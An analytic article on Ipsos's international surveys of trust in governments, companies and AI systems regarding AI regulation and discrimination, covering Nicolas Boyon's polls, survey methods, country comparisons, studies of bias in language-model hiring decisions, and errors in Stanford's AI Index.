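# Ipsos surveys on public trust in governments and companies to regulate AI: Nicolas Boyon's polls and the AI Monitor

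## What are these surveys, and what was Nicolas Boyon's part in them?

Ipsos, a market research and polling company founded in France in 1975, has surveyed public attitudes to artificial intelligence (AI) around the world since 2019. Each survey covers about 30 countries and some 20,000 adults, nearly all of whom answer online. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva organisation behind the Davos meetings, commissioned the early surveys. Since 2024 the series has come out every year as the Ipsos AI Monitor. It includes questions on whether people trust that their government will regulate AI responsibly, that companies using AI will protect personal data, and that AI systems will not discriminate.

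Nicolas Boyon, a senior vice president in Ipsos's US public affairs practice, was the contact for the 2019 and 2022 surveys and for part of the 2023 material. His colleague Matt Carmichael then took over. The question about trust in governments first appears in 2025, under Carmichael, so no poll that carries Boyon's name measured that trust. Boyon's polls did measure how tightly people wanted to restrict AI.

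### The two polls of 2019

Ipsos (2019) published the first poll on July 1, 2019, after interviewing 20,107 adults in 27 countries for the Forum. The findings featured at the Forum's summer meeting in Dalian, China. Respondents read a short definition of AI ("the simulation of human intelligence by machines, especially computer systems") and rated their agreement with four statements on a five-point scale from strongly agree to strongly disagree.

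| Statement, in short | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' use of AI needs stricter regulation than now | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| The government's use of AI needs stricter limits than now | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| I am worried about the use of AI | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Ban AI altogether | 19% | 33% | 48% |

Supporters of stricter rules outnumbered opponents by at least two to one for companies and by a smaller ratio for governments, but supporters were not a majority in either case. Only 18% agreed strongly about companies and 14% about governments. The statement about governments concerned their own use of AI. Someone could want tighter limits on police use of AI and still trust the state to regulate business, so the 40% agreement with that statement doesn't measure distrust in government as a regulator.

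Age, income and education made almost no difference. Among people under 35, 38% wanted tighter limits on government use, compared with 41% of those over 35. Men and women differed most on worry, which 44% of women and 39% of men reported.

Ipsos' *Global Citizens OK with Government Use of AI and Facial Recognition* (2019) followed on September 12 and covered 26 countries. Respondents chose between three positions on whether their government should use AI and facial recognition to maintain order. About 65% accepted it only in certain circumstances and under strict regulation, 19% would allow as much as needed even if citizens lost privacy, and 16% would never allow it. A majority in every country chose limited use under strict regulation, from 54% in Sweden to 74% in Malaysia. Support for a total ban was highest in Germany, at 24%, and support for unlimited use was highest in India, at 32%.

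The choice of answers probably increased support for the middle position. One alternative explicitly involved a loss of privacy and the other guaranteed everyone's privacy "at all times", so only the middle answer suited people with moderate views. The 65% who chose it show that few people wanted either extreme, but the result doesn't show which regulations they had in mind or whether they expected the government to obey them.

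Both polls seem to come from a single round of interviews. Ipsos dates the fieldwork for the September poll to May 24–June 7, 2019. The July release gives the same dates in its method note but April 19–May 3 in its text. The September poll covers the same countries as the July one except Saudi Arabia, and its total sample is smaller by about 1,000 people, the size of the Saudi sample.

### From the Forum's polls to the AI Monitor

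The Forum's next survey came out on January 5, 2022. Ipsos' *Opinions about AI vary depending on countries’ level of economic development* (2022) is mostly about AI in daily life and leaves out the earlier statements about restriction. Half of respondents said they trusted companies that use AI as much as other companies. The World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022) has a new definition of AI, "computers and robots doing things which traditionally require human intelligence". Both releases have two totals for the number of respondents, 19,504 and 19,054. The national samples add up to roughly 19,500, so the second looks like a misprint.

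ChatGPT had been public for half a year by the time of Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023). Ipsos presented this edition as its own survey and added the questions on personal data and on discrimination. Ipsos (2024) introduced the name AI Monitor, and Carmichael's introduction treats the 2023 survey as the second instalment. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) counts 2025 as the fourth annual survey. Both counts start the series in 2022 and exclude the two polls of 2019.

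Carmichael wrote in the introduction to Ipsos (2025) that the company had for years seen excitement and nervousness about AI differ greatly between countries. It added the government question that year to test possible reasons, one of which was that people are calmer where they trust the state to regulate AI.

| Published | Survey | Countries | Adults | Fieldwork | Ipsos name on the documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
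| July 2019 | Poll for the Forum | 27 | 20,107 | May–June 2019 | Boyon |
| September 2019 | AI and facial recognition | 26 | 19,106 | May–June 2019 | Boyon |
| January 2022 | Survey for the Forum | 28 | 19,504 | November–December 2021 | Boyon |
| July 2023 | Global Views on A.I. | 31 | 22,816 | May–June 2023 | Boyon and Carmichael |
| June 2024 | AI Monitor | 32 | 23,685 | April–May 2024 | Carmichael |
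| June 2025 | AI Monitor | 30 | 23,216 | March–April 2025 | Carmichael |
| 2026 | AI Monitor | 32 | 23,532 | March–April 2026 | Local staff, on the Indian documents |

The handover happened in 2023, but without a clear break. The full report lists only Boyon as a contact on its last page. Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023), the worldwide press release of July 10, lists Carmichael as the contact. Ipsos' *Australians most nervous globally about AI* (2023), released a day later, has Boyon's name at the head of each page.

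A contact line shows who was answerable for a poll but not who wrote the questions. The evidence for 2019 is slightly better. The web version of the July release, Ipsos' *New Global Poll* (2019), lists Boyon as the author and gives his title as Global Advisor lead. Global Advisor is the online platform on which Ipsos runs these surveys, so he was in charge of more than the press work.

None of these documents quotes Boyon. Any comments in the releases come from other people, such as Kay Firth-Butterfield, then the Forum's head of AI, in 2022, or David Elliott of Ipsos Australia in 2023. The closest thing to an opinion from Boyon is a remark in the July 2019 text that, contrary to what some might expect, attitudes to AI hardly differed by age, income, education or gender. By 2023, however, Ipsos was reporting clearly more trust among young people.

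### How Ipsos makes a figure

The respondents are people who have agreed to take online surveys. SME Channels' *The New Nerve Centre of Hope* (2026), an article on another Global Advisor survey from the same spring as the latest AI Monitor, identifies their source as the Ipsos Online Panel. In a paper on its methods, Ipsos recommends combining several online sources so that one covers people another misses. Even combined, these sources don't reach people who are offline, and in almost every country Ipsos also excludes anyone aged 75 or over.

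In 2025 Ipsos interviewed about 2,000 people in Japan, 2,200 in India, 1,000 in each of ten countries including the United States, Germany and Brazil, and 500 in each of the other 18 countries.

Ipsos then weights the answers so that each national sample matches the latest census. If people under 35 are 30% of a country's adults but 40% of respondents, each of their answers gets a weight of 0.75. This corrects imbalances in traits that a census records, but it can't correct a sample in which people of every age are unusually urban or well off. In 2025 Ipsos considered 17 national samples representative of adults under 75. It described twelve others (Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Indonesia, Ireland, Malaysia, Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand and Türkiye) as more urban, more educated or more affluent than the population, and advises reading their results as the views of the more "connected"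 segment. Most of the countries with the highest trust in AI are among those twelve, so their higher trust may partly reflect who was able to answer.

Ipsos reports the precision of its polls as a credibility interval, which is plus or minus 3.5 percentage points for 1,000 people and 5 points for 500. These intervals are slightly wider than the standard margins of error for random samples of those sizes, which are 3.1 and 4.4 points (1.96 × √(0.25/n)). The Ipsos reports don't give a confidence level, but palewi.re's *ipsos credibility interval*, an independent calculator for the Ipsos method, uses 95% by default. The interval is Bayesian, meaning that the pollster starts with prior knowledge, such as earlier surveys, and updates it with the new answers.

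The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, objected to the practice. AAPOR's *Understanding a “credibility interval”* (2012) urged caution because the figure depends on a statistical model and its assumptions, whereas the familiar margin of error rests on random sampling. In its reply, *Our Brave New World*, Ipsos agreed that a margin of error has no place in online polls and called its own approach an experiment in a changing field. The remaining dispute is whether to print a plus-or-minus figure that most readers will mistake for a margin of error. The safest reading is that the interval covers chance variation among the sort of people who join panels and reflects little of how they differ from everyone else.

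Even if the interval is accurate, it is too wide to support many small comparisons. The uncertainties of two separate samples combine as √(a² + b²), so a difference between two countries with 500 interviews each, or between two years in one such country, needs to exceed about 7 points to fall outside the combined uncertainty. With 1,000 interviews each, the threshold is about 5 points.

The headline "global" number is the country average, a plain mean of the national results, so Singapore counts as much as India. Ipsos warns that this average does not describe the world's population. The list of countries also changes from year to year. China was in the survey in 2024, out in 2025 and back in 2026. One country that scores 30 points above the rest raises a 32-country average by about a point, which is as much as the average often moves in a year. Ipsos sometimes corrects for these changes.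 Between the 2021 and 2023 surveys, the share of people who said AI makes them nervous rose 13 points, from 39% to 52%, but it rose 12 points in the 24 countries that Ipsos compared directly.

### India's change of method

India was in both of those surveys but is missing from the 24, presumably because Ipsos had changed how it interviewed people there. In 2021 it questioned about 500 Indians online. From 2023 to 2025 it used a separate operation, IndiaBus, which interviewed about 1,800 people face to face and 400 online, all from the upper and middle classes (A, B and C) of cities and larger towns.

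Ipsos changed the method again in 2026. The Indian sample is now about 1,000 people, all online, and the India report, Ipsos (2026), describes them as members of NCCS A, the top class in the country's standard consumer classification. Suresh Ramalingam, the head of Ipsos India, acknowledged in the company's Indian press release, Ipsos (2026), that the views are those of a higher social class and lean urban. The share of Indians claiming a good understanding of AI rose from 67% to 82% in a year. Some of that rise may be real, but dropping classes B and C and ending in-person interviews would probably have raised the figure anyway. The same doubt applies to every other Indian change between 2025 and 2026, including those on trust.

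### The wording, and why 2019 stands apart

All three trust questions take the form of a statement with which people agree or disagree:

- Government question, from 2025: "I trust the government of ... to regulate AI responsibly", with the country's name filled in.
- Data question, from 2023: "I trust that companies that use artificial intelligence will protect my personal data".
- Bias question, from 2023: "I trust artificial intelligence to not discriminate or show bias", followed by "towards any group of people".

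Respondents judge governments on whether they will regulate AI "responsibly", a word each person can interpret freely, but judge companies only on how they handle personal data, which is fairly concrete. A respondent might trust a company with personal data and still doubt its conduct in every other respect.

The answer scale changed too. In 2019, about a third of respondents chose "neither agree nor disagree". The 2024 and 2025 charts don't include that answer. On the trust questions, they show an average of only 9% to 12% of people outside the agree and disagree groups, without a label. Ipsos mentions "don't know" and missing answers in its method notes, which would fit a group of that size. Later respondents almost certainly had to lean towards agreeing or disagreeing.

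A neutral option alone can move a result by 20 points. Excluding the neutral third of respondents in 2019 raises support for stricter regulation of companies from 48% to 71%, and for stricter limits on governments from 40% to about 63%, though nobody knows how the undecided would have split. Comparing the 48% from 2019 with any AI Monitor figure would therefore mix a change in opinion with a change in question format. Ipsos also asked about restriction in 2019 but about trust in the AI Monitor.

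## Do people trust governments and companies to manage AI?

### Trust in governments

In spring 2025 Ipsos found that, on average across the countries surveyed, 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly and 37% did not. The 2026 report has no new result for this question, so the 2025 figures are the latest.

| | Agree | Disagree | Rest (probably "don't know") |
|---|---|---|---|
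| 30-country average | 54% | 37% | 9% |
| Singapore | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Indonesia | 76% | 18% | 6% |
| Malaysia | 73% | 19% | 8% |
| Germany | 49% | 42% | 9% |
| Great Britain | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Hungary | 33% | 59% | 8% |
| Japan | 32% | 51% | 17% |
| United States | 31% | 58% | 11% |

More people trust than distrust their government in 22 of the 30 countries. More distrust than trust it in South Korea (by only 47% to 46%), France, Canada, Great Britain, Hungary, Japan and the United States. Australians are evenly split.

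Trust averages 63% in the twelve countries with connected samples and 46% in the 17 with samples that Ipsos considers representative. Connected samples are more urban, educated or affluent than the population, so the overall majority depends on the less representative samples. The eight most trusting countries are India and seven of the twelve with connected samples. Among the countries with representative samples, Poland and Argentina have the highest trust, at 61% each.

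Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) presents the American 31% as the lowest of any country surveyed. It is the lowest figure, but Japan and Hungary are within two points of it, well inside the credibility interval. Slightly more Hungarians than Americans disagree (59% against 58%). Japan's score is low partly because many people there gave no opinion. Among people who gave an answer, trust is 35% in the US, 36% in Hungary and 39% in Japan. The survey does support placing the US in a bottom group of three, because Britain, the next country up, is 8 points above the US, and chance would explain a gap of only about 5.

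People who don't trust the government to regulate AI responsibly may have opposite reasons. Some may expect it to do too little, and others may expect clumsy or excessive rules. In the US, at least, low trust goes together with a wish for regulation. In an August 2025 Ipsos poll for Reuters, *Most Americans support government regulation of AI*, 68% of Americans said the government should regulate AI to ensure public safety, and 61% said it should do so to ensure economic stability.

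### Trust in companies that use AI

Ipsos has asked about companies for longer. In its *Global Opinions and Expectations about Artificial Intelligence* (2022), 50% of people agreed that they trust companies that use AI as much as they trust other companies, and 52% agreed in the 2023 survey.

This question measures whether people trust a company less because it uses AI. It is a poor measure of how much they trusted the company to begin with, because someone who distrusts all companies equally can agree with the statement. Agreement varied widely by country in the 2022 report. It was 76% in China, 73% in Saudi Arabia and 68% in India, compared with 35% in the United States and Great Britain and 34% in Canada and France.

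Differences within countries were much smaller. Agreement was 54% among people under 35 and 44% among those aged 50 to 74, and 56% among the most educated and 45% among the least. The education gap gives a rough idea of how much a connected sample could inflate trust. If it were the same everywhere, a sample of only highly educated people would score about 6 points above the average, well short of the 17 points that separate connected from representative samples on the government question. The comparison is loose, because the questions differ and people who never answer online surveys may differ in other ways, but it suggests that much of the gap between countries is real.

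On the data question, the average was 50% in 2023 and has been slightly lower since.

| Trust AI-using companies with personal data | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country average | 50% | 47% | 48% | 47% |
| India | 64% | 60% | 66% | 74% |
| Indonesia | 68% | 66% | 72% | 58% |
| Singapore | 54% | 56% | 64% | 52% |
| Great Britain | 42% | 41% | 33% | 37% |
| France | 32% | 35% | 31% | 26% |

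India has the highest result of 2026 and France has the lowest. India's rise coincided with a change in its survey method. Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) describes Britain's result as part of a "trust deficit" because it is 10 points below the average, though Britain has regained some of the 8 points it lost between 2024 and 2025.

Between 2025 and 2026, results fell by 14 points in Indonesia and 12 in Singapore, both more than the 7 points or so that chance could explain. Singapore's result is back near its 2023 and 2024 levels, which makes 2025 the unusual year, while Indonesia's is 8 points below its previous low. Any single jump can be misleading, as Malaysia's result fell from 61% in 2023 to 52% in 2024 and then rose to 62% in 2025.

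The apparent recovery in the yearly average, from 47% in 2024 to 48% in 2025, comes from rounding. Ipsos's published national figures average about 47.5% for both years.

Changes in the list of countries also move the average. China (66%) and New Zealand (39%) were in the survey in 2024 but not in 2025, and without them the 2024 average would have been 47.2%. Between 2025 and 2026, the average for the 28 countries comparable in both years fell from about 47.1% to 45.9%. The published 2026 average is higher, at 47%, because it includes four other countries that average roughly 55%. A comparison with "the world average" therefore depends partly on which countries were included that year. The list for a single year can also vary by source. Stanford HAI notes that Ipsos gave it Chinese data for 2025, although Ipsos's published report for that year leaves China out.

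Comparing the same countries from year to year can show whether trust in companies has fallen. Chance errors in different countries partly cancel out, so a change in the average of about 30 countries has an uncertainty of only about 1.2 points. In the 30 countries surveyed in both 2023 and 2024, the average fell from 49.4% to 47.0%, which is twice that uncertainty. Trust very probably declined between those years and has not recovered since. It may have fallen slightly further in 2026, but the drop from 2025 is only about as large as the uncertainty.

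The youngest adults account for much of the early decline. The share of Gen Z who trust companies with personal data fell from 55% to 49% between 2023 and 2024, while the share in each older generation moved by no more than 2 points. Gen Z had been the most trusting group but fell behind Millennials, at 51%.

### Governments compared with companies

Ipsos concluded in 2025 that people are more likely to trust governments than business on AI, citing averages of 54% who trust their government to regulate AI and 48% who trust companies with their data. Governments score higher in 23 countries and lead by at least 8 points in 16 of them. The widest leads, of 17 points, are in Singapore, Chile and Sweden. The scores are tied in Thailand and Peru. Companies lead in Hungary, Italy, South Africa, the United States and India, but by more than 4 points only in Hungary, where 55% trust companies with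 their data and 33% trust the government to regulate AI.

The answers to the two questions are hard to compare because they concern different tasks, regulating AI and protecting personal data. Many countries had hardly any rules for AI in 2025, whereas years of leaks and targeted advertising had made people familiar with careless handling of personal data. One heading in the 2025 report adds to the difficulty by referring to "companies developing AI", although the question is about companies that use it, such as a bank with an AI chatbot.

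Ipsos' *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) used a better-matched pair of questions, but only in the United States. It surveyed 1,023 adults in June 2023 from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting home addresses. It found that 83% did not trust the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, and 72% did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. Government did better, as in the 2025 headline, though both results were poor. Only 15% said they trusted the developers, less than half the 33% of Americans who trusted AI-using companies with personal data in the 2025 AI Monitor. The surveys differ in year and type of sample, but a gap that large suggests that trust depends a great deal on the task and the kind of company asked about.

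The American poll also suggests that trust in government to regulate AI depends on who is in power. In 2023, under a Democratic president, 88% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats did not trust the federal government to regulate AI, while the parties' distrust of companies differed by only 5 points. By February 2026, under a Republican president, Democrats had become the more sceptical party, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). By then, distrust of government regulation (67%) exceeded distrust of companies (59%), according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

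If people in other countries answer the same way, the government question partly measures support for the current government. That could explain why Hungary ranks ninth of 30 for trust in companies but 28th for trust in government. An election could then change a country's score without any new AI policy.

The headline is therefore a fair summary of two sets of scores, but it doesn't show that people would rather leave AI to governments than to companies. To show that, Ipsos would have to ask people in every country about the same task for both, such as preventing harm from AI.

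### Trust, excitement and nervousness

Ipsos suggests in its 2025 report that low trust in government "could certainly account for some of the high levels of nervousness" about AI in the US. It adds that many of the countries most excited about AI also have high trust in regulation. The report plots trust against nervousness but gives no figure for the correlation.

The usual number is a correlation, written r. It runs from −1 to 1. A value near 1 means that countries above average on one question are nearly always above average on the other, a value near −1 means that they are nearly always below it, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship. For national results x and y, with averages x̄ and ȳ, the formula is:

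r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Each country adds to the top line if it is on the same side of both averages and subtracts from it if it is on opposite sides. The bottom line only scales the result. The published tables for the 30 countries of 2025 give these correlations:

| Share of people in a country who... | Correlation with excitement | Correlation with nervousness |
|---|---|---|
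| trust their government to regulate AI responsibly | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| trust AI-using companies with personal data | 0.82 | −0.05 |
| expect AI to improve their country's economy | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The data support the second half of Ipsos's suggestion, that trust in government and excitement about AI products go together. The correlation across countries is 0.71, which means that in a straight-line fit one measure accounts for about half of the variation in the other (0.71² = 0.50). In 2022, Ipsos described trust in AI-using companies as "highly correlated" with people's claimed understanding of AI based on a weaker correlation of 0.59, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

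But regulation doesn't seem to have a special role. Excitement is even more closely related to trust in companies and to hopes for the economy, and Ipsos considers the economic outlook perhaps the most compelling explanation. Countries with high trust in government also tend to have high trust in companies (a correlation of 0.80). These answers may reflect general optimism about AI, or about the country's direction, more than separate judgments about regulators, companies and growth.

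Trust in government has practically no correlation with nervousness. With 30 countries, chance can easily produce a correlation of up to about 0.36 in either direction. Several countries contradict the theory. Japan has almost the lowest trust in government and is by far the least nervous country, at 29%. Singapore has the highest trust, yet 58% of its people are nervous, more than the average of 53%. Australians are the most nervous, at 67%, but they trust their government considerably more than Americans do.

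Differences in how readily people agree with survey statements could be hiding a link between distrust and nervousness about AI. In some countries people are more likely to agree with almost any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence. In India 65% of respondents said AI products excite them, 65% said the products make them nervous, 65% trusted the government and 66% trusted companies. In Japan all four figures were below average. If these differences raise or lower all of a country's answers together, they push trust and nervousness in the same direction and can cancel out a tendency for distrustful countries to be more nervous.

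The 17 countries with representative samples give some support to Ipsos's theory. Among them, the correlation between trust in government and nervousness is −0.26, or a more substantial −0.64 without Japan. The −0.64 is the best evidence for the theory, but it depends on leaving out the country that fits worst. Across all the surveyed countries except Japan, including those without representative samples, the correlation is only −0.15. Four of the 16 countries that give the −0.64 are English-speaking (the US, Canada, Great Britain and Australia), and they could be nervous for reasons they share, such as the same news and films. Among the other 12, the correlation is −0.50, which chance could produce with so few countries.

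Even a strong correlation between countries would not show what makes individuals nervous. If countries with more nervous people did have less trust in government, the nervous people within each country could still be the ones who trust it most, perhaps because they count on the state to restrain AI. To test the theory, Ipsos would need to compare nervousness between people who trust the government and people who distrust it in the same country. It has the individual answers to do this, but the 2025 report gives only national totals for both questions.

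## Do people trust AI systems not to discriminate?

On average across the countries Ipsos surveys, slightly more than half of people agree that they trust AI not to discriminate or show bias towards any group. The figure was 56% in 2023 and 54% in 2024, and it has hardly changed since.

| Trust AI not to discriminate | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country average | 56% | 54% | 54% | 55% |
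| China | – | 76% | – | 80% |
| India | 66% | 63% | 67% | 80% |
| Argentina | 61% | 60% | 61% | 63% |
| Brazil | 66% | 56% | 54% | 57% |
| United States | 38% | 41% | 37% | 41% |
| Great Britain | 47% | 44% | 38% | 38% |
| Sweden | 33% | 33% | 28% | 33% |

The 2026 results range from 80% in India and China to 33% in Sweden. In the 29 countries with results for each of the first three years, the average fell from 56.0% to 54.3%, slightly more than chance would explain, and then stayed there. The rise to 55% in 2026 probably doesn't reflect a real change in trust, because China's return to the survey alone adds about 0.8 points, and India's jump coincided with a change in its survey method.

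Trust in Britain fell 9 points between 2023 and 2025, well over the 5 or so that chance could explain. Trust in Canada followed almost the same path, from 44% to 41% to 35%. American trust stayed between 37% and 41% throughout, so the decline isn't common to all English-speaking countries.

### AI compared with people

In 2024 Ipsos added a companion statement, "I trust people not to discriminate or show bias towards any group of people". On average 45% agreed in both 2024 and 2025, and 47% in 2026. Ipsos concluded in 2025 that "we trust AI more than people not to discriminate". That is true of the averages, where trust in AI has been 8 or 9 points higher each year.

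AI's lead over people varies widely by country. In 2025 it averaged 19 points in the six Latin American countries and reached 25 in Poland, but it averaged about 1 point in the five English-speaking countries. AI and people were within 5 points in 13 of the 30 countries, and people were slightly ahead in Singapore, Italy and Ireland. In 2026 AI led by 26 points in Brazil (57% to 31%) and 24 in Argentina (63% to 39%), while people were slightly ahead in Great Britain, Australia and New Zealand. AI's lead in Argentina has been 26, 23 and 24 points in successive years, which is too steady to be the result of sampling error.

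The 2024 report overstates its findings when it says that people in 29 of 32 countries believe AI is less likely to discriminate than humans. The 29 include Singapore, Australia and Italy, where AI led by only one point. They also include Sweden, where AI led by 13 points but only 33% of people trusted AI and 20% trusted other people. The 6-point average lead printed on the report's chart is also unreliable, since the national leads on the same chart average 9 points.

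A 9-point lead also doesn't mean that most individuals trust AI more than people. It could come from just 9 respondents in 100 who trust AI but not people, if everyone else gave the same answer to both statements. The true share is probably higher, because some respondents will trust people but not AI, and each of them offsets one who trusts AI but not people.

Younger people are more trusting on both questions, as Ipsos found in 2025:

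| Generation | Trust AI | Trust people | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gen Z | 61% | 49% | 12 points |
| Millennials | 57% | 47% | 10 points |
| Gen X | 51% | 44% | 7 points |
| Baby Boomers | 44% | 39% | 5 points |

Gen Z's trust in AI not to discriminate is 17 points higher than Baby Boomers', and its trust in people not to discriminate is 10 points higher. More than half of the gap on AI could therefore come from Gen Z being more trusting in general, or more inclined to agree with survey statements. The rest seems specific to AI.

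### What agreement might mean

Many respondents may think discrimination requires a motive, which a machine lacks. Experiments support this explanation best. In seven studies with 1,757 participants, Li et al. found that people considered the same decision less discriminatory when an AI made it than when a human did. Participants assumed that the AI was neutral and the human selfish or malicious. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination*, also based on seven studies, attributes the same tendency to a belief that algorithms are more accurate and less emotional. *For Me or Against Me?* also found that even people who receive an unfavourable decision think it fairer, and react less negatively, if it came from an AI.

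An AI system can treat groups unequally without a motive, for example by copying patterns in past decisions. Someone who agrees with the Ipsos statement may only mean that AI has no prejudices, and may have no view on whether its results are equal across groups.

However, Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people rated risk assessments as less fair when an algorithm made them, even though the human assessments were equally accurate and equally biased. This is compatible with the experiments that favour machines if people think a fair decision takes more than a lack of prejudice, for example attention to their own circumstances. So people who trust AI not to discriminate may not be willing in general to let it decide.

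Comparing AI with people may affect the answers. Florian Stoeckel and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely AI and human recruiters were to discriminate against them in public-sector hiring, randomizing which came first. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, those who considered AI first became more worried about human recruiters, and those who considered humans first became less worried about AI. Both effects favor AI, so some of its lead in the Ipsos surveys could come from asking about both AI and people, although trust in AI did not rise in 2024, when Ipsos added the statement about people.

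People may also turn to machines because they distrust each other. *External attribution to economic inequality increases algorithm preference* (Wu, 2025) gives some indirect support for this. In seven experiments with 961 participants, people who attributed inequality to external factors preferred algorithmic decisions more strongly, in settings including healthcare and recruitment. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* similarly found that people who expect discrimination are more interested in having an algorithm evaluate them.

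Countries with more trust in people not to discriminate also tend to have more trust in AI, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 30 countries surveyed in 2025. We would expect the opposite if distrust of people produced trust in AI. AI's lead is also hardly any larger where trust in people is low (a correlation of −0.14, which chance could easily produce). Brazil, Argentina and Poland fit the explanation, but Sweden and the Netherlands have the lowest trust in people on this question and only modest leads for AI. Both countries usually rank near the top in surveys of general trust in others, so their low scores here may reflect awareness of discrimination more than dislike of fellow citizens.

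Lack of knowledge probably accounts for some answers. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) attributes its many neutral and "do not know" responses to a lack of information or experience. The Ipsos charts show no such neutral group, so some of the 54% who agreed in 2025 were presumably guessing. The OECD also found that people were more willing to believe that AI would make public services better and more efficient than that it would be fair.

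There is little sign that ignorance makes people more trusting. In countries where more people say they know which products use AI, more people also trust it not to discriminate (a correlation of 0.84), although they may know less than they claim. *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice* (2025) reports a more direct test, an experiment with 716 participants in which explaining that algorithms learn from past human decisions had no effect on their views. That fact is central to understanding biased AI, so public education may change these survey answers less than expected.

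People are more inclined to agree with almost any statement in some countries than in others. This habit could raise both a country's trust in AI and its trust in people, and so contribute to the correlation of 0.85. Subtracting one percentage from the other largely removes this effect, so AI's lead is more comparable between countries than the raw percentages are. The habit can't explain why Argentines give such different answers to two nearly identical statements.

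A habit of agreeing with survey statements probably doesn't explain most of the variation in trust in AI. In 2025 Ipsos also asked people whether they agreed that products that use AI should have to disclose it. If habit were the main cause, the countries that trust AI most should also agree most with this statement, but the correlation is only 0.15. India has high trust in AI but is second from last on disclosure, at 67%, while the Netherlands, where trust is low, is at 84%. The test is imperfect because large majorities everywhere want disclosure, and sceptics have good reason to want it most. Ipsos could measure the habit properly by giving half the sample a reversed statement, such as "I expect AI to discriminate".

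### Whether AI systems do discriminate

Researchers have tested AI systems for discrimination most directly in hiring, by giving language models job applications that differ only in the candidate's apparent race or sex. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models with pairs of résumés and compared how often each group got a callback. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, called back candidates with White-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names. Field experiments have found a similar gap among human employers. The models from 2024 onwards either had no significant gap or favoured Black-sounding names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, whereas the later models favoured women or neither sex.

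The paper suggests that later training overcorrected the bias that models learn from their data and then came closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit that account. They favoured White names in 2023, Black names by a smaller margin in 2024, and neither in 2026. But the evidence for the reversal is weaker than it looks, because only one model represents the period before 2024.

A stricter test found even less bias. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), Vohra and Ravikiran registered their hypotheses in advance and varied only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that none of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing. Without that correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false positives even if the models were perfectly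 fair. Asking the model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

Studies with other designs do find discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six models that anyone can download and varied the wording of the job advertisement. Language that stressed assertiveness and independence lowered women's scores, and coded exclusionary language lowered those of non-White candidates. The effects were 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates, on a scale where 0 means no difference between two sets of scores and 1 means they don't overlap at all. The main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's group, which may be why these effects are much larger than in audits that change only a name.

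AI bias can also involve age, which gets less attention than race and sex. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested ten base models, which are models that haven't yet been trained to act as assistants. Five of the ten gave significantly lower results to applicants over 40. Five of the ten also favoured Black applicants, while three disfavoured them.

The Ipsos statement refers to bias towards "any group of people", and taken literally it is false of AI in general. Even a model that favours a disadvantaged group is biased. The belief that AI discriminates less than people is easier to defend, at least for hiring. *A Brave New World of Hiring*, a field experiment with real applicants, found several cognitive biases in human recruiters' assessments that the AI tool did not share, and the tool was better at predicting who would later find work. Results depend heavily on the system and the task, and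 a model with a smaller average bias than a human's could still do more harm if many employers use it. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can try another company, but *Monocultural Biases* warns that models with similar biases can shut the same people out everywhere.

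## Who uses the figures, and do other surveys agree?

The main user of the Ipsos figures is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Many people who quote the figures take them from there and credit Stanford, so mistakes in the Index can spread widely.

### Stanford's AI Index

Capstick (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, correctly reported that trust in companies to protect personal data and trust in AI not to discriminate both fell between 2023 and 2024. But the heading above these results overstates them as growing scepticism about "the ethical conduct of AI companies", when Ipsos had asked only whether companies that use AI would protect personal data. Capstick also treats the average across countries as a share of "the global population", a reading Ipsos warns against. The chapter highlights a sharp drop in trust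 in companies in Malaysia, which reversed completely in the next survey.

The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index correctly quotes Ipsos's finding that 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI, and makes it a chapter highlight as the lowest result "of any country surveyed". The next page reports a Pew survey in which 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, but doesn't discuss the difference. In the web version, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a chart description mistakenly gives Singapore's result as 91% instead of 81%.

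Some averages in the 2026 edition also differ from Ipsos's own. It puts the share of people who see more benefits than drawbacks in AI products at 59% in 2025, whereas Ipsos published 56%. One known reason for such differences is that Stanford's data include the unpublished Chinese results. This explains small discrepancies, such as 55% instead of 54% for trust in AI not to discriminate, but it can't fully explain the 59%. Even if every Chinese respondent had agreed, the average would have risen only to (30 × 56 + 100) / 31 = 57.4%. The remaining gap is unexplained, and it affects the chapter's first highlight, that optimism rose from 55% to 59% in a year. In Ipsos's averages, the rise was 1 point.

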